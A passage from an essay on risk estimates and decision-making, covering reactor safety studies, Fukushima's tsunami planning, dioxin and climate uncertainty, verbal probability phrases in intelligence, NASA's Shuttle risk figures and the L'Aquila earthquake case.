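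The result depends on whether one counts accidents or melted cores. Two accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is a rate of one per 7,500, which is inside the study's range. Four melted cores is one per 3,750, just outside it. The counts differ because of a common-cause failure, in which one wave disabled several reactors at once. The comparison is also rough because reactors differ between countries and most have become safer since 1979. Still, WASH-1400 seems to have been wrong by a factor of a few rather than a thousand.

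That is a much smaller error than the one in the formula's example, mainly because one in 20,000 is much larger than one in a billion. A hidden flaw can easily make the true risk many times higher than an estimate of one in a billion, but only a serious flaw could do the same to an estimate of one in 20,000. The study's smallest figures, such as the one-in-five-billion chance of dying in a reactor accident, were therefore probably its least reliable, and they were also the most likely to reassure people.

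### What risk analysts do now

Reactor risk assessment has changed a good deal since the Lewis review. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a successor to WASH-1400 that covered five plants. Where data were poor, its analysts asked panels of experts for their judgements and carried the disagreements through to the results, so the report gave a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

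The commission's present guidance separates three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each number a range and calculate how the ranges affect the answer. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model itself is correct. Analysts list the assumptions that matter most, replace each with a plausible alternative and see whether the decision would change. The regulator needs to know, for example, if a plant looks safe only under one theory of how its pump seals behave. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. Analysts can work out a pessimistic upper limit for a hazard that someone has noticed but not modelled in detail, but they have no way to calculate one for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

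None of this gives a value for the second term of the formula. Analysts do not usually estimate the chance that their whole assessment is mistaken and add it to the total, which is understandable given how little anyone knows about that number. American regulators describe their decisions as "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". To get approval to relax a safety requirement, a plant's owner must show that the calculated increase in risk is small, keep adequate safety margins and several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, and monitor the effects of the change. These requirements make deaths less likely if the calculation is wrong, even though regulators can't say how likely such an error is. For example, a containment building can hold back radioactivity from an accident that no analyst foresaw.

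## Does the search for a better estimate delay action?

People who distrust an estimate can guard against the chance that it is wrong, as American reactor regulators do, or they can pay for a better one and decide later. Deciding later is sometimes sensible, and a short calculation can help them judge when.

### When it makes sense to wait

Suppose a hazard may or may not be real, and a study will settle the question. Let p be the probability that it is real, c the cost of preventing it, and L the loss if it strikes. Let q be the chance that a real hazard strikes before the study is finished.

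Acting now costs c. Someone who waits pays nothing if the hazard turns out not to be real. If it is real, she suffers the loss with probability q, and otherwise pays for prevention once she has the answer. Her expected cost is therefore

$$p\,[\,qL + (1-q)\,c\,].$$

Suppose a decision-maker faces a hazard that has a 10 per cent chance of being real. Prevention costs 1 and the loss would be 100. Let q be the chance that a real hazard causes the loss before she learns it is real. If q is 20 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (20 + 0.8) = 2.08, which is more than the cost of prevention, so she should act now. If q is 5 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × (5 + 0.95) = 0.595, so she should wait. The two choices have the same expected cost when q is about 9 per cent.

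The hazard is equally likely and equally bad in both cases, so she cannot decide whether to wait from the 10 per cent estimate alone. She also has to know how fast the study is compared with the hazard. And she must be willing to act on the study's result, because ignoring the hazard permanently would mean a loss of 10.

The formula assumes that the study ends on time with a clear answer. Suppose instead that each study lasts a year and ends with a call for another, and that the hazard, if real, has a 5 per cent chance of striking each year. Waiting looks right each time, but over five years a real hazard has a 23 per cent chance of striking, and the expected cost of waiting that long is about 2.34, more than twice the cost of acting at the start.

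The formula also leaves out the price of the study, the harm a precaution may do, the chance that the precaution fails and the time it takes to build. If a sea wall takes four years to build, the danger lasts for four years after the study ends. The formula also assumes that whoever pays for prevention bears the loss. If a company would bear only 20 of the 100, it loses just 0.48 by waiting when q is 20 per cent. The company will want another study even though everyone together would be better off if it acted.

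### The 15.7-metre wave

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a tsunami of about six metres. In July 2002 a Japanese government committee estimated a roughly 20 per cent chance of a large, tsunami-causing earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's east coast. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the committee thought such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. Also in 2002, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami at the plant, and TEPCO refused, according to testimony reported by The Japan Times (2018).

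In 2006 the regulator told all operators to reassess their plants. TEPCO gave the tsunami calculation to an affiliated company, which reported around April 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres on the southeast side of the site and leave water about 2.6 metres deep beside one of the reactor buildings. TEPCO began considering countermeasures, but that summer it stopped and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the committee's assessment instead.

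People involved disagree about why. A former TEPCO manager testified that Sakae Muto, later a vice-president, ordered staff to scrap the plans as the expected cost of construction grew, according to The Diplomat's *Ex-TEPCO Executive Downplays Role in Fukushima Nuclear Meltdown* (2018). Muto told the court that the original data had little credibility and that re-examining the estimate was "an appropriate procedure". The Japan Times reported that he was offended by the claim that he had been buying time. A company spokesman quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* called the calculation a trial that assumed severe conditions and lacked a reasonable model of where the wave would start.

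Makoto Takao, one of TEPCO's tsunami specialists, testified that the company's own study had put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. He treated this as a reason to act rather than as reassurance, because engineers had to take earthquakes of that likelihood into account.

The formula gives a rough idea of whether waiting made sense. If the chance of such an earthquake was 20 per cent over 30 years, it was about 2 per cent between the summer of 2008 and March 2011. Suppose Muto thought the committee was as likely to be right as wrong, and put the loss at ¥13 trillion, the damages that a Tokyo court later ordered former executives to pay. Waiting would then have been a mistake if protection cost less than about ¥255 billion. If only a quarter of those earthquakes would have flooded the plant, the limit falls to about ¥65 billion. On these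 figures, the decision to wait is debatable for a large sea wall, but much less so for watertight doors or spare batteries on higher ground.

On 7 March 2011 TEPCO gave the regulator a briefing paper on studies suggesting that a tsunami could reach 10 metres. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site up to 5.5 metres deep and knocked out the emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The Hindu quoted Hideyuki Hirakawa, an expert on governance and science at Osaka University, as saying, "There is absolutely nothing you can do in four days." He thought an earlier decision could have left the plant prepared.

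### What inquiries and courts concluded

In 2012 NAIIC, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, called the Fukushima nuclear accident a man-made disaster that people could and should have foreseen. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes the commission's finding that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed" decisions. A 2014 US National Academy of Sciences report, cited in the International House of Japan's own investigation (2026), named the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor.

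In 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan held, with one judge dissenting, that the state did not owe residents damages for failing to make TEPCO act, because action would probably not have helped. Before the accident, sea walls were the main protection against tsunamis at nuclear plants, and TEPCO would have designed one for the 15.7-metre estimate, which predicted flooding from the southeast. The actual tsunami came from a far larger earthquake than the estimate assumed and also flooded the site from the east.

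On that view, TEPCO's delay may not have caused the accident. But the argument depends on what the industry would have done with the estimate, and it does not show that the loss of emergency power was unavoidable.

Japan's criminal courts acquitted Muto. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned the ¥13 trillion order in June 2025 because it thought the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a wave. That view is hard to reconcile with NAIIC's conclusion. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine cases brought by evacuees, which left in place rulings that TEPCO must pay damages and the state need not. TEPCO lost another case that October, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident whether or not it was at fault, so an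 order to pay does not by itself mean that TEPCO was wrong to wait.

### Two decades on dioxin

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than twenty years trying to improve its estimate of the danger from dioxins, toxic chemicals that form when people burn waste or bleach paper with chlorine. In 1985 the agency rated the worst of them as the most potent carcinogen it had ever assessed, based largely on experiments with rats. Paper companies and some scientists replied that small doses might be harmless, because dioxin acts only after binding to a particular receptor in the cell. In 1991 the agency's head, William Reilly, ordered a reassessment.

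In a 1994 draft, the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that dioxin was about as dangerous as it had thought, and that doses not far above those in ordinary diets might harm the immune system and children's development. Outside reviewers asked for changes, and the agency produced new drafts in 2000 and 2003. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the 2003 draft and, in 2006, asked for a fuller treatment of the uncertainty, including a calculation that allowed for a safe dose. It also urged the agency to finish quickly. In February 2012 the agency published a safe daily dose for effects other than cancer, but left the cancer estimate, the original subject of the dispute, for later.

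The EPA regulated the main sources of dioxin before it finished the reassessment. In the 1990s it issued strict rules for incinerators and paper mills, and by its own count American dioxin releases fell by about 90 per cent between 1987 and 2000. The delay mattered more where a rule depended on the safe dose. From 1998 the agency generally aimed to clean the soil around homes to 1,000 parts per trillion of dioxin. After it published the safe dose in 2012, it used a level of about 50, so people on contaminated land had lived for years with a limit about twenty times looser.

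### A range that hardly moved

Research can also go on for decades without making an estimate much more precise. One example is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 an American panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013.

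Scientists had learned a good deal in those 34 years. Charney's panel had little more than a few early models and its own judgement, while the IPCC of 2013 could draw on satellites, ice cores and a century of temperature records to give the true value at least a two-in-three chance of being in the range. But a government waiting for a narrower range would have waited until 2021, when the IPCC gave 2.5°C to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, the middle of Charney's range. By then, carbon dioxide had risen from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to 416.

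A study is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision. Knowing the climate sensitivity would help a government decide how fast to cut emissions, since 4.5°C is three times as much warming as 1.5°C. But the cheapest cuts would probably have been worth making at either end of the range, so the uncertainty was not a good reason to delay them.

The best argument for waiting is that prevention became cheaper. A solar panel costs a tiny fraction of what it did in 1979, so a country that waited saved money on every panel it later bought. But the price fell largely because some governments and companies bought panels while they were expensive, so it would have fallen much more slowly if every country had waited.

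### The Atlantic currents

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north towards Europe, and estimates of the risk that it will collapse have changed a great deal. Ta Nea's *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026) reports that Stefan Rahmstorf put the risk at perhaps 5 per cent for many years, but said in April 2026 that it now seemed to be above 50 per cent.

He was responding to a new study that compared climate models with measurements, including the ocean's surface temperature and saltiness. The models that matched best tended to show the greatest weakening of the current. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* reports that the study projected a slowdown of 43 to 59 per cent by 2100, about 60 per cent more weakening than earlier models gave. Laura Jackson of the UK's Met Office told Live Science that it was still an open question which projections were most likely.

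That July another group ran 21 simulations and estimated a 10 to 23 per cent chance that collapse was already unavoidable. According to tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, the chance rose to 80 per cent if the world did not reach net zero emissions until 2100. A Met Office scientist warned that the model had limitations and that others needed to check the result. The 10 to 23 per cent estimate is not directly comparable with Rahmstorf's, because a collapse that can still be avoided may later become unavoidable.

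In the simulations, the current fully collapsed on average 84 years after the collapse had become unavoidable, so a government that waited until the current visibly failed would be decades too late. For a hazard like this, the q in the formula has to be the chance that the disaster becomes unavoidable during the study, not the chance that it happens then.

Experts do not agree that such a point exists. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 to discuss the evidence expected the current to weaken but disagreed about whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. They also thought the evidence for total collapses in the distant past was weaker than it had once seemed. A study described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse*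 (2026) suggests that the outcome may depend on how fast the Earth warms, in which case there may be no single safe temperature to find.

Rahmstorf's estimate rose at least tenfold, but his advice stayed the same because he already considered a 5 per cent risk far too high to accept. Anyone who agreed with him had no reason to wait for the new estimate before acting.

One compromise is to adjust policy as evidence comes in. *Atlantin merivirrat heikkenevät oletettua voimakkaammin*, in Kansan Uutiset, reports researchers' proposals for a monitoring and warning system led by the Nordic countries, with emissions targets that tighten as the risk of collapse grows. This would be a good plan if the warnings were reliable, but the experts who met in June broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are not yet fit for use on the real ocean, partly because of false alarms. Until they are,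 the absence of a warning could be falsely reassuring.

### Demands for certainty as a tactic

The sociologist William Freudenburg and colleagues argued in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008) that demands for certainty are often a political and economic tactic. Most scientific findings are matters of probability, so if an agency may not regulate until the evidence is unambiguous, opponents can defeat most regulations or postpone them, often for decades, while the profitable activity continues. A company can do this by keeping the question open, without having to prove that its product is safe.

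Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* describes two decisions by US officials. On 21 December 2004 a government task force recommended keeping a ban on importing prescription drugs from Canada because it "could not be sure" they would be safe. The next day the Forest Service decided it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Officials were unsure about the danger in both cases, but they kept one safeguard and removed the other, so uncertainty alone cannot explain their decisions.

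There is direct evidence that the tobacco industry used this tactic. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* quotes an executive who wrote that "doubt is our product", and says that tobacco companies employed scientists for 50 years to deny that smoking causes disease. It is harder to say how common the tactic is. Freudenburg and colleagues called their study exploratory, and they drew on controversies that others had already documented, which are likely to include the worst cases.

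Some people who ask for more evidence have no commercial interest in the outcome. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes vested interests, but also scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Waiting is a good habit for a researcher, who loses little by publishing a year later, but a bad rule for a regulator when people are breathing a chemical that may be harmful.

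### How often are alarms false?

If regulators stopped waiting for better estimates, they would presumably act against some hazards that turned out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this had happened. Their study is a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of cases in which governments mostly acted too late. They gathered 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four were.

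About a third of the 88 supposed false alarms were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In others, no government had regulated anything, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the remedy had created a new danger. The four that were false alarms, all in the United States, led to extra maize planting in 1971 against a blight that did not return, warning labels on saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

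Four in 88 is not the rate at which precautions prove needless, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints, not a sample of regulations. They also counted an alarm as false only if governments had acted and scientists had later become highly confident that the danger did not exist. Evidence that strong is rare. When they wrote, the international body that classifies carcinogens had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic. The study shows that critics had exaggerated their list, but an uncertain hazard may still turn out not to exist.

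Acting on a false alarm can also be a good decision. In the example with a slow study and a 10 per cent chance that the hazard was real, the right choice was to act at once, even though this would prove unnecessary nine times out of ten.

A new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 flu pandemic had killed 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. In financial terms alone, a vaccine that could prevent such a pandemic was worth buying if the chance of one was above about 2 per cent.

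But vaccinating people at once also did harm. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, some of them died as a result, and the pandemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Others thought this too slow, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began. They disagreed about q. The adviser's plan would have spared people a needless injection, but it risked vaccinating them too late if the virus had spread.

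More evidence has prevented harm in other cases. In the late 1970s American officials considered banning nitrites, which preserve meat but can form carcinogens in the body. A ban might have caused more deaths from botulism, a severe food poisoning that nitrites help to prevent. The government instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add chemicals that block the carcinogens from forming. Hansen and Tickner report that the nitrite left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism.

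In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer of thalidomide for better evidence that the drug was safe. Her demands delayed approval until doctors in other countries discovered that it was causing severe birth defects. She could safely insist on more evidence because nobody could sell the drug in the United States while she waited.

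### Did the number cause the delay?

An estimate delays action if officials would have acted sooner with a different estimate, or with none. If they would have waited anyway, they are only citing it as a reason. Nobody can observe what they would have done, but what happened when a better estimate arrived offers some evidence.

The range for climate sensitivity narrowed by half in 2021, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels later set new records, so that uncertainty was probably not what had stopped most governments from acting. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* repeats a similar judgement from the first volume of *Late Lessons*, that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

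TEPCO is a harder case. It did not act on the committee's 20 per cent estimate in 2002, and in 2008 it responded to a far more detailed calculation by asking for another study. The company seems to have cited uncertainty to avoid an expense. But Muto's objection that nobody had shown such an earthquake could start off Fukushima applied to both figures, and he may have believed it. Both times, TEPCO's managers doubted a figure that should have alarmed them, rather than taking reassurance from a low probability.

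The dioxin limits for soil are the clearest example of a delay caused by waiting for a number. Officials wanted to base the limits on an official safe dose, which the agency did not publish until 2012.

People who commission a study can make it harder to use as an excuse for delay if they state beforehand which result would make them act, and what they will do if there is no answer by a fixed date. They can also take cheap, temporary precautions while they wait. For example, a town council that orders another survey of its dam can lower the reservoir until the surveyors report.

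## Do words reassure less than numbers?

A council that won't publish a shaky estimate of its dam's risk must still tell residents something, probably that a failure is "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". Blaming probabilities for false reassurance therefore requires showing that such words would have reassured people less. Intelligence analysts, rocket engineers and earthquake officials have all relied on words instead of numbers, and their records don't show that words are better at avoiding false reassurance.

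### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies advised their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official (not the physicist who criticised the collider reports), recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, who had read the phrase as meaning something much less likely.

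Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80. They had argued over the text and signed it without noticing that some of them expected an attack and others did not. If a precaution had been worth taking only when the chance of an attack was above 50 per cent, a reader who took the phrase to mean 20 would have done nothing, even though Kent thought he had told that reader to act.

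Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem by giving each phrase a range of odds.

| Phrase | Chance of the event | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's table works well for questions such as whether a country will invade its neighbour, but poorly for catastrophes. Ord's estimate of one in six, or about 17 per cent, has no label because "almost certainly not" stops at 12 per cent and "probably not" starts at 20. Rahmstorf once put the chance that the Atlantic currents would collapse at 5 per cent, which he considered far too high a risk to take, but in the table that is "almost certainly not". Kent noticed the problem himself, though the only remedy he could offer was to use more words. In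 a footnote, he wrote that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, yet an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than he intends.

Kent reserved the word "possible" for important events whose odds analysts had no evidence to estimate, and he forbade his staff to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". He hoped the word would prompt readers to make contingency plans, much as Schellnhuber hopes that climate scientists will study possibilities whose probability they can't calculate. Kent also saw that this could fail, because readers who see "possible" applied to many trivial events stop paying attention to it.

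Kent's colleagues never adopted the table. The opponents he called "poets" thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and they pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully a writer expresses it. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports a survey of intelligence staff that found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about most other expressions.

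Kent suspected that analysts also liked vague phrases because they protect the writer. Someone who reports a "serious possibility" of an attack can claim to have been right whether or not it comes. A forecaster who says 65 per cent can make the same claim about a single forecast, but over many forecasts readers can check whether such events happened about 65 per cent of the time.

### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

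Ten years later, a similar phrase helped start an invasion. The CIA was training Cuban exiles to land in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and President Kennedy, who had just taken office, asked the military to review the plan. In February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

Brigadier General David Gray, who led the review, later said his committee had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) reports that the new administration took it as something like an endorsement. The odds Gray had in mind were about 30 to 70 according to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), and three to one against according to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

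A careful reader could have found warnings in the rest of the review. The Chiefs wrote that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the landing force. They called its supply arrangements "marginal at best" and noted that the men had no training in landing from the sea. But they did not say how much any of these points mattered, so a busy president could not weigh them against the words "fair chance".

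Writing "30 per cent" would probably not have stopped the invasion. Later in February three officers inspected the exiles' camp in Guatemala, whose location the *New York Times* had already published. They put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the landing would fail without surprise. The chance of success was therefore at most 15 per cent, half of what Gray seems to have had in mind. The Chiefs had these explicit odds and still told the president that the plan could be expected to achieve initial success.

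Bates and Rosenbloom say the Chiefs stayed silent partly because they regarded the operation as the CIA's business and thought it impertinent to offer unrequested opinions. The "fair chance" estimate also applied to a different plan, a landing near the city of Trinidad, from which defeated exiles could escape into the mountains. In March Kennedy asked for somewhere quieter, and the CIA chose the Bay of Pigs, which was surrounded by swamps and 80 miles from the mountains. The Chiefs still preferred Trinidad, but the senior civilians who read their report seem to have overlooked this. On 17 April about 1,400 exiles landed, and within three days Castro's forces had killed or captured most of them.

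Kennedy could hardly have mistaken a figure of 30 per cent for approval, and when the site changed he could have asked for a new one.

### NASA gives up on numbers

NASA began describing risk in words rather than numbers after a calculation gave a result it disliked. Early in the Apollo programme, a planning team calculated that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely from the Moon, even if every part of the system worked at least as well as anything built before. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, writes that NASA's administrator feared such figures "could do irreparable harm" if they became public. NASA cancelled the work and avoided numerical risk estimates from then on.

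The story has several versions. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) also mentions an analysis that put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent", and NASA's own account, in a guide to probabilistic risk assessment, begins "Legend has it". Whichever figure reached the administrator, it was far too pessimistic about the spacecraft that eventually flew. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the odds against six landings in seven would have been about ten million to one.

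*Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) gives two explanations for such a large error. The first is that analysts used pessimistic failure rates for individual parts, which made the missions look hopeless when combined across thousands of parts. The second is that the alarm itself contributed to some of Apollo's success, because engineers who expected deaths worked obsessively to prevent them, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. Both may be true. But NASA's managers concluded that statistics exaggerate danger and that good engineering takes care of it, and the head of reliability and safety for Apollo decided that "statistics don't count for anything".

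NASA then designed the Space Shuttle without calculating its risk. To save weight and money, the designers put the crew beside the fuel tank and boosters instead of above them, and left out the escape system that earlier spacecraft had carried. Jones considers the decision to abandon risk analysis the ultimate cause of both later disasters. That is probably too strong, since Congress had little enthusiasm for the Shuttle and NASA might have overridden a calculation under the same budget pressure. But the designers would have found it harder to leave out the escape system quietly if they had been required to report how that changed the crew's chances of survival.

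### One in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a rubber seal (an O-ring) in one of the solid-fuel boosters. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

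The engineers also disagreed with each other. For a failure of the main engines alone, those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated one in 300, the manufacturer's engineers one in 10,000, and an independent consultant one or two in 100. For solid-fuel rockets, though, there was evidence from past flights, in which NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about one in 25. Feynman thought that one in 50 was fairer for a mature design, that great care might bring it below one in 100, and that one in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

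NASA officials rejected this comparison because the other rockets had carried no people. They wrote that with astronauts on board, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or should be. The officials described their approach as "engineering judgment" in place of "numerical probability usage". As an example of this judgement, Jones describes a study in which a contractor found that boosters of this type failed about once in 40 flights, but the study's NASA sponsor "decided to assume" one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000.

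The most reassuring number, "one in 100,000", came from an organisation that had given up calculating such numbers. It expressed the managers' belief that the Shuttle was very safe. If the figure had been right, the chance of a loss within the first 25 flights would have been about one in 4,000, compared with 22 per cent if the engineers were right. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was therefore strong evidence against the figure, yet Jones reports that NASA's chief engineer still defended it after the accident.

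Officials also described the danger in falsely reassuring words. O-rings had come back eroded from earlier shuttle flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in an experiment. Officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin in a design that works as planned, and the designers had not planned for any erosion. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam when a bridge first carries traffic, the design is faulty and the bridge has no safety factor.

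The best evidence for those who distrust numbers comes from the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because they feared the cold would stiffen the seals. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the inquiry that he could not quantify his concern when asked, and could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". The managers, who had accepted a baseless figure of one in 100,000 for years, treated the lack of a figure as a reason to ignore the warning, and went ahead with the launch.

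Boisjoly could have had a figure, however, from the records available before the launch. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only those records to estimate at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at just below freezing, and about 2 per cent if NASA had waited until it was 16°C. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear link between temperature and damage. The link appeared when the statisticians added the flights with undamaged seals, nearly all of which were in warm weather.

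### Two losses in 135 flights

After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council reviewed how NASA judged the Shuttle's risks. According to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1996), it found that the agency relied too much on qualitative ratings and recommended methods such as probabilistic risk assessment. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, explains that the ratings had helped engineers list hazards, but nobody could reliably rank those hazards or add them up. AI companies have the same problem when they rate dangers only in words.

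The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged Columbia's wing at launch, and the craft broke up as it returned.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
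| Limited assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Full assessment, 2006 | 1 in 67 | 2.0 |
| Full assessment, 2009 | 1 in 85 | 1.6 |

The chance of two or more losses was about 39 per cent at a risk of one in 100, and about one in a million at a risk of one in 100,000.

The close match in the last two rows is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts already knew about both accidents. A fairer test is what a good assessment would have found beforehand. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used everything that engineers had learned in 30 years to estimate the risk at each stage of the programme, and found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her estimate of the risk on the first flight as one in 12. If that is right, even the working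 engineers were far too optimistic, and NASA had only about a 12 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss.

Benjamin and colleagues then excluded what was learned from the two accidents. They concluded that a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have put the risk at about a fifth of its true value. Since the true risk was one in 12, the estimate would have been about one in 60. This is a serious error, but the estimate from NASA's managers was too low by a factor of about 8,000. An astronaut who heard "one in 60" would have known that she was doing something very dangerous.

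Numerical risk estimates, unlike phrases such as "very safe", can also be multiplied to allow for unknown risks. Benjamin and colleagues compared early and late failure rates for several rockets. The total risk at first was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers built in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which used proven technology, there was almost no difference. They propose that designers of a new system add a margin for unknown risks before they claim to have met a safety target.

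### L'Aquila

Officials in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, gave no probability of a large earthquake. A long series of small earthquakes had shaken the city since late 2008, and a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, caused further alarm by predicting larger ones from radon measurements. On 31 March 2009 Italy's Civil Protection Department held a meeting there of its scientific commission on major risks. In a phone call that police recorded, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, described the meeting to a local official as a media operation to calm the public.

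At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed L'Aquila in 1703 was improbable in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out. But in a television interview, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told residents that according to the scientists there was no danger, and that the situation was favourable because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine.

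The claim about energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so it would take nearly 3,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck the city at 3.32 am on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families in the area customarily spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Two noticeable tremors occurred in the hours before the earthquake, and relatives later testified that some victims had stayed in bed because of what officials had told them.

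In October 2012 a court sentenced De Bernardinis and six scientists to six years in prison for manslaughter. The judge faulted them for a superficial assessment of the risk and for reassuring people, though much of the foreign press reported that Italy had convicted seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who had turned "improbable" into "no danger". It cut his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

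After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan how science could help. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes. It advised governments to publish up-to-date probabilities regularly instead, in quiet periods as well as alarming ones, and to decide in advance which precautions to take at which probabilities.

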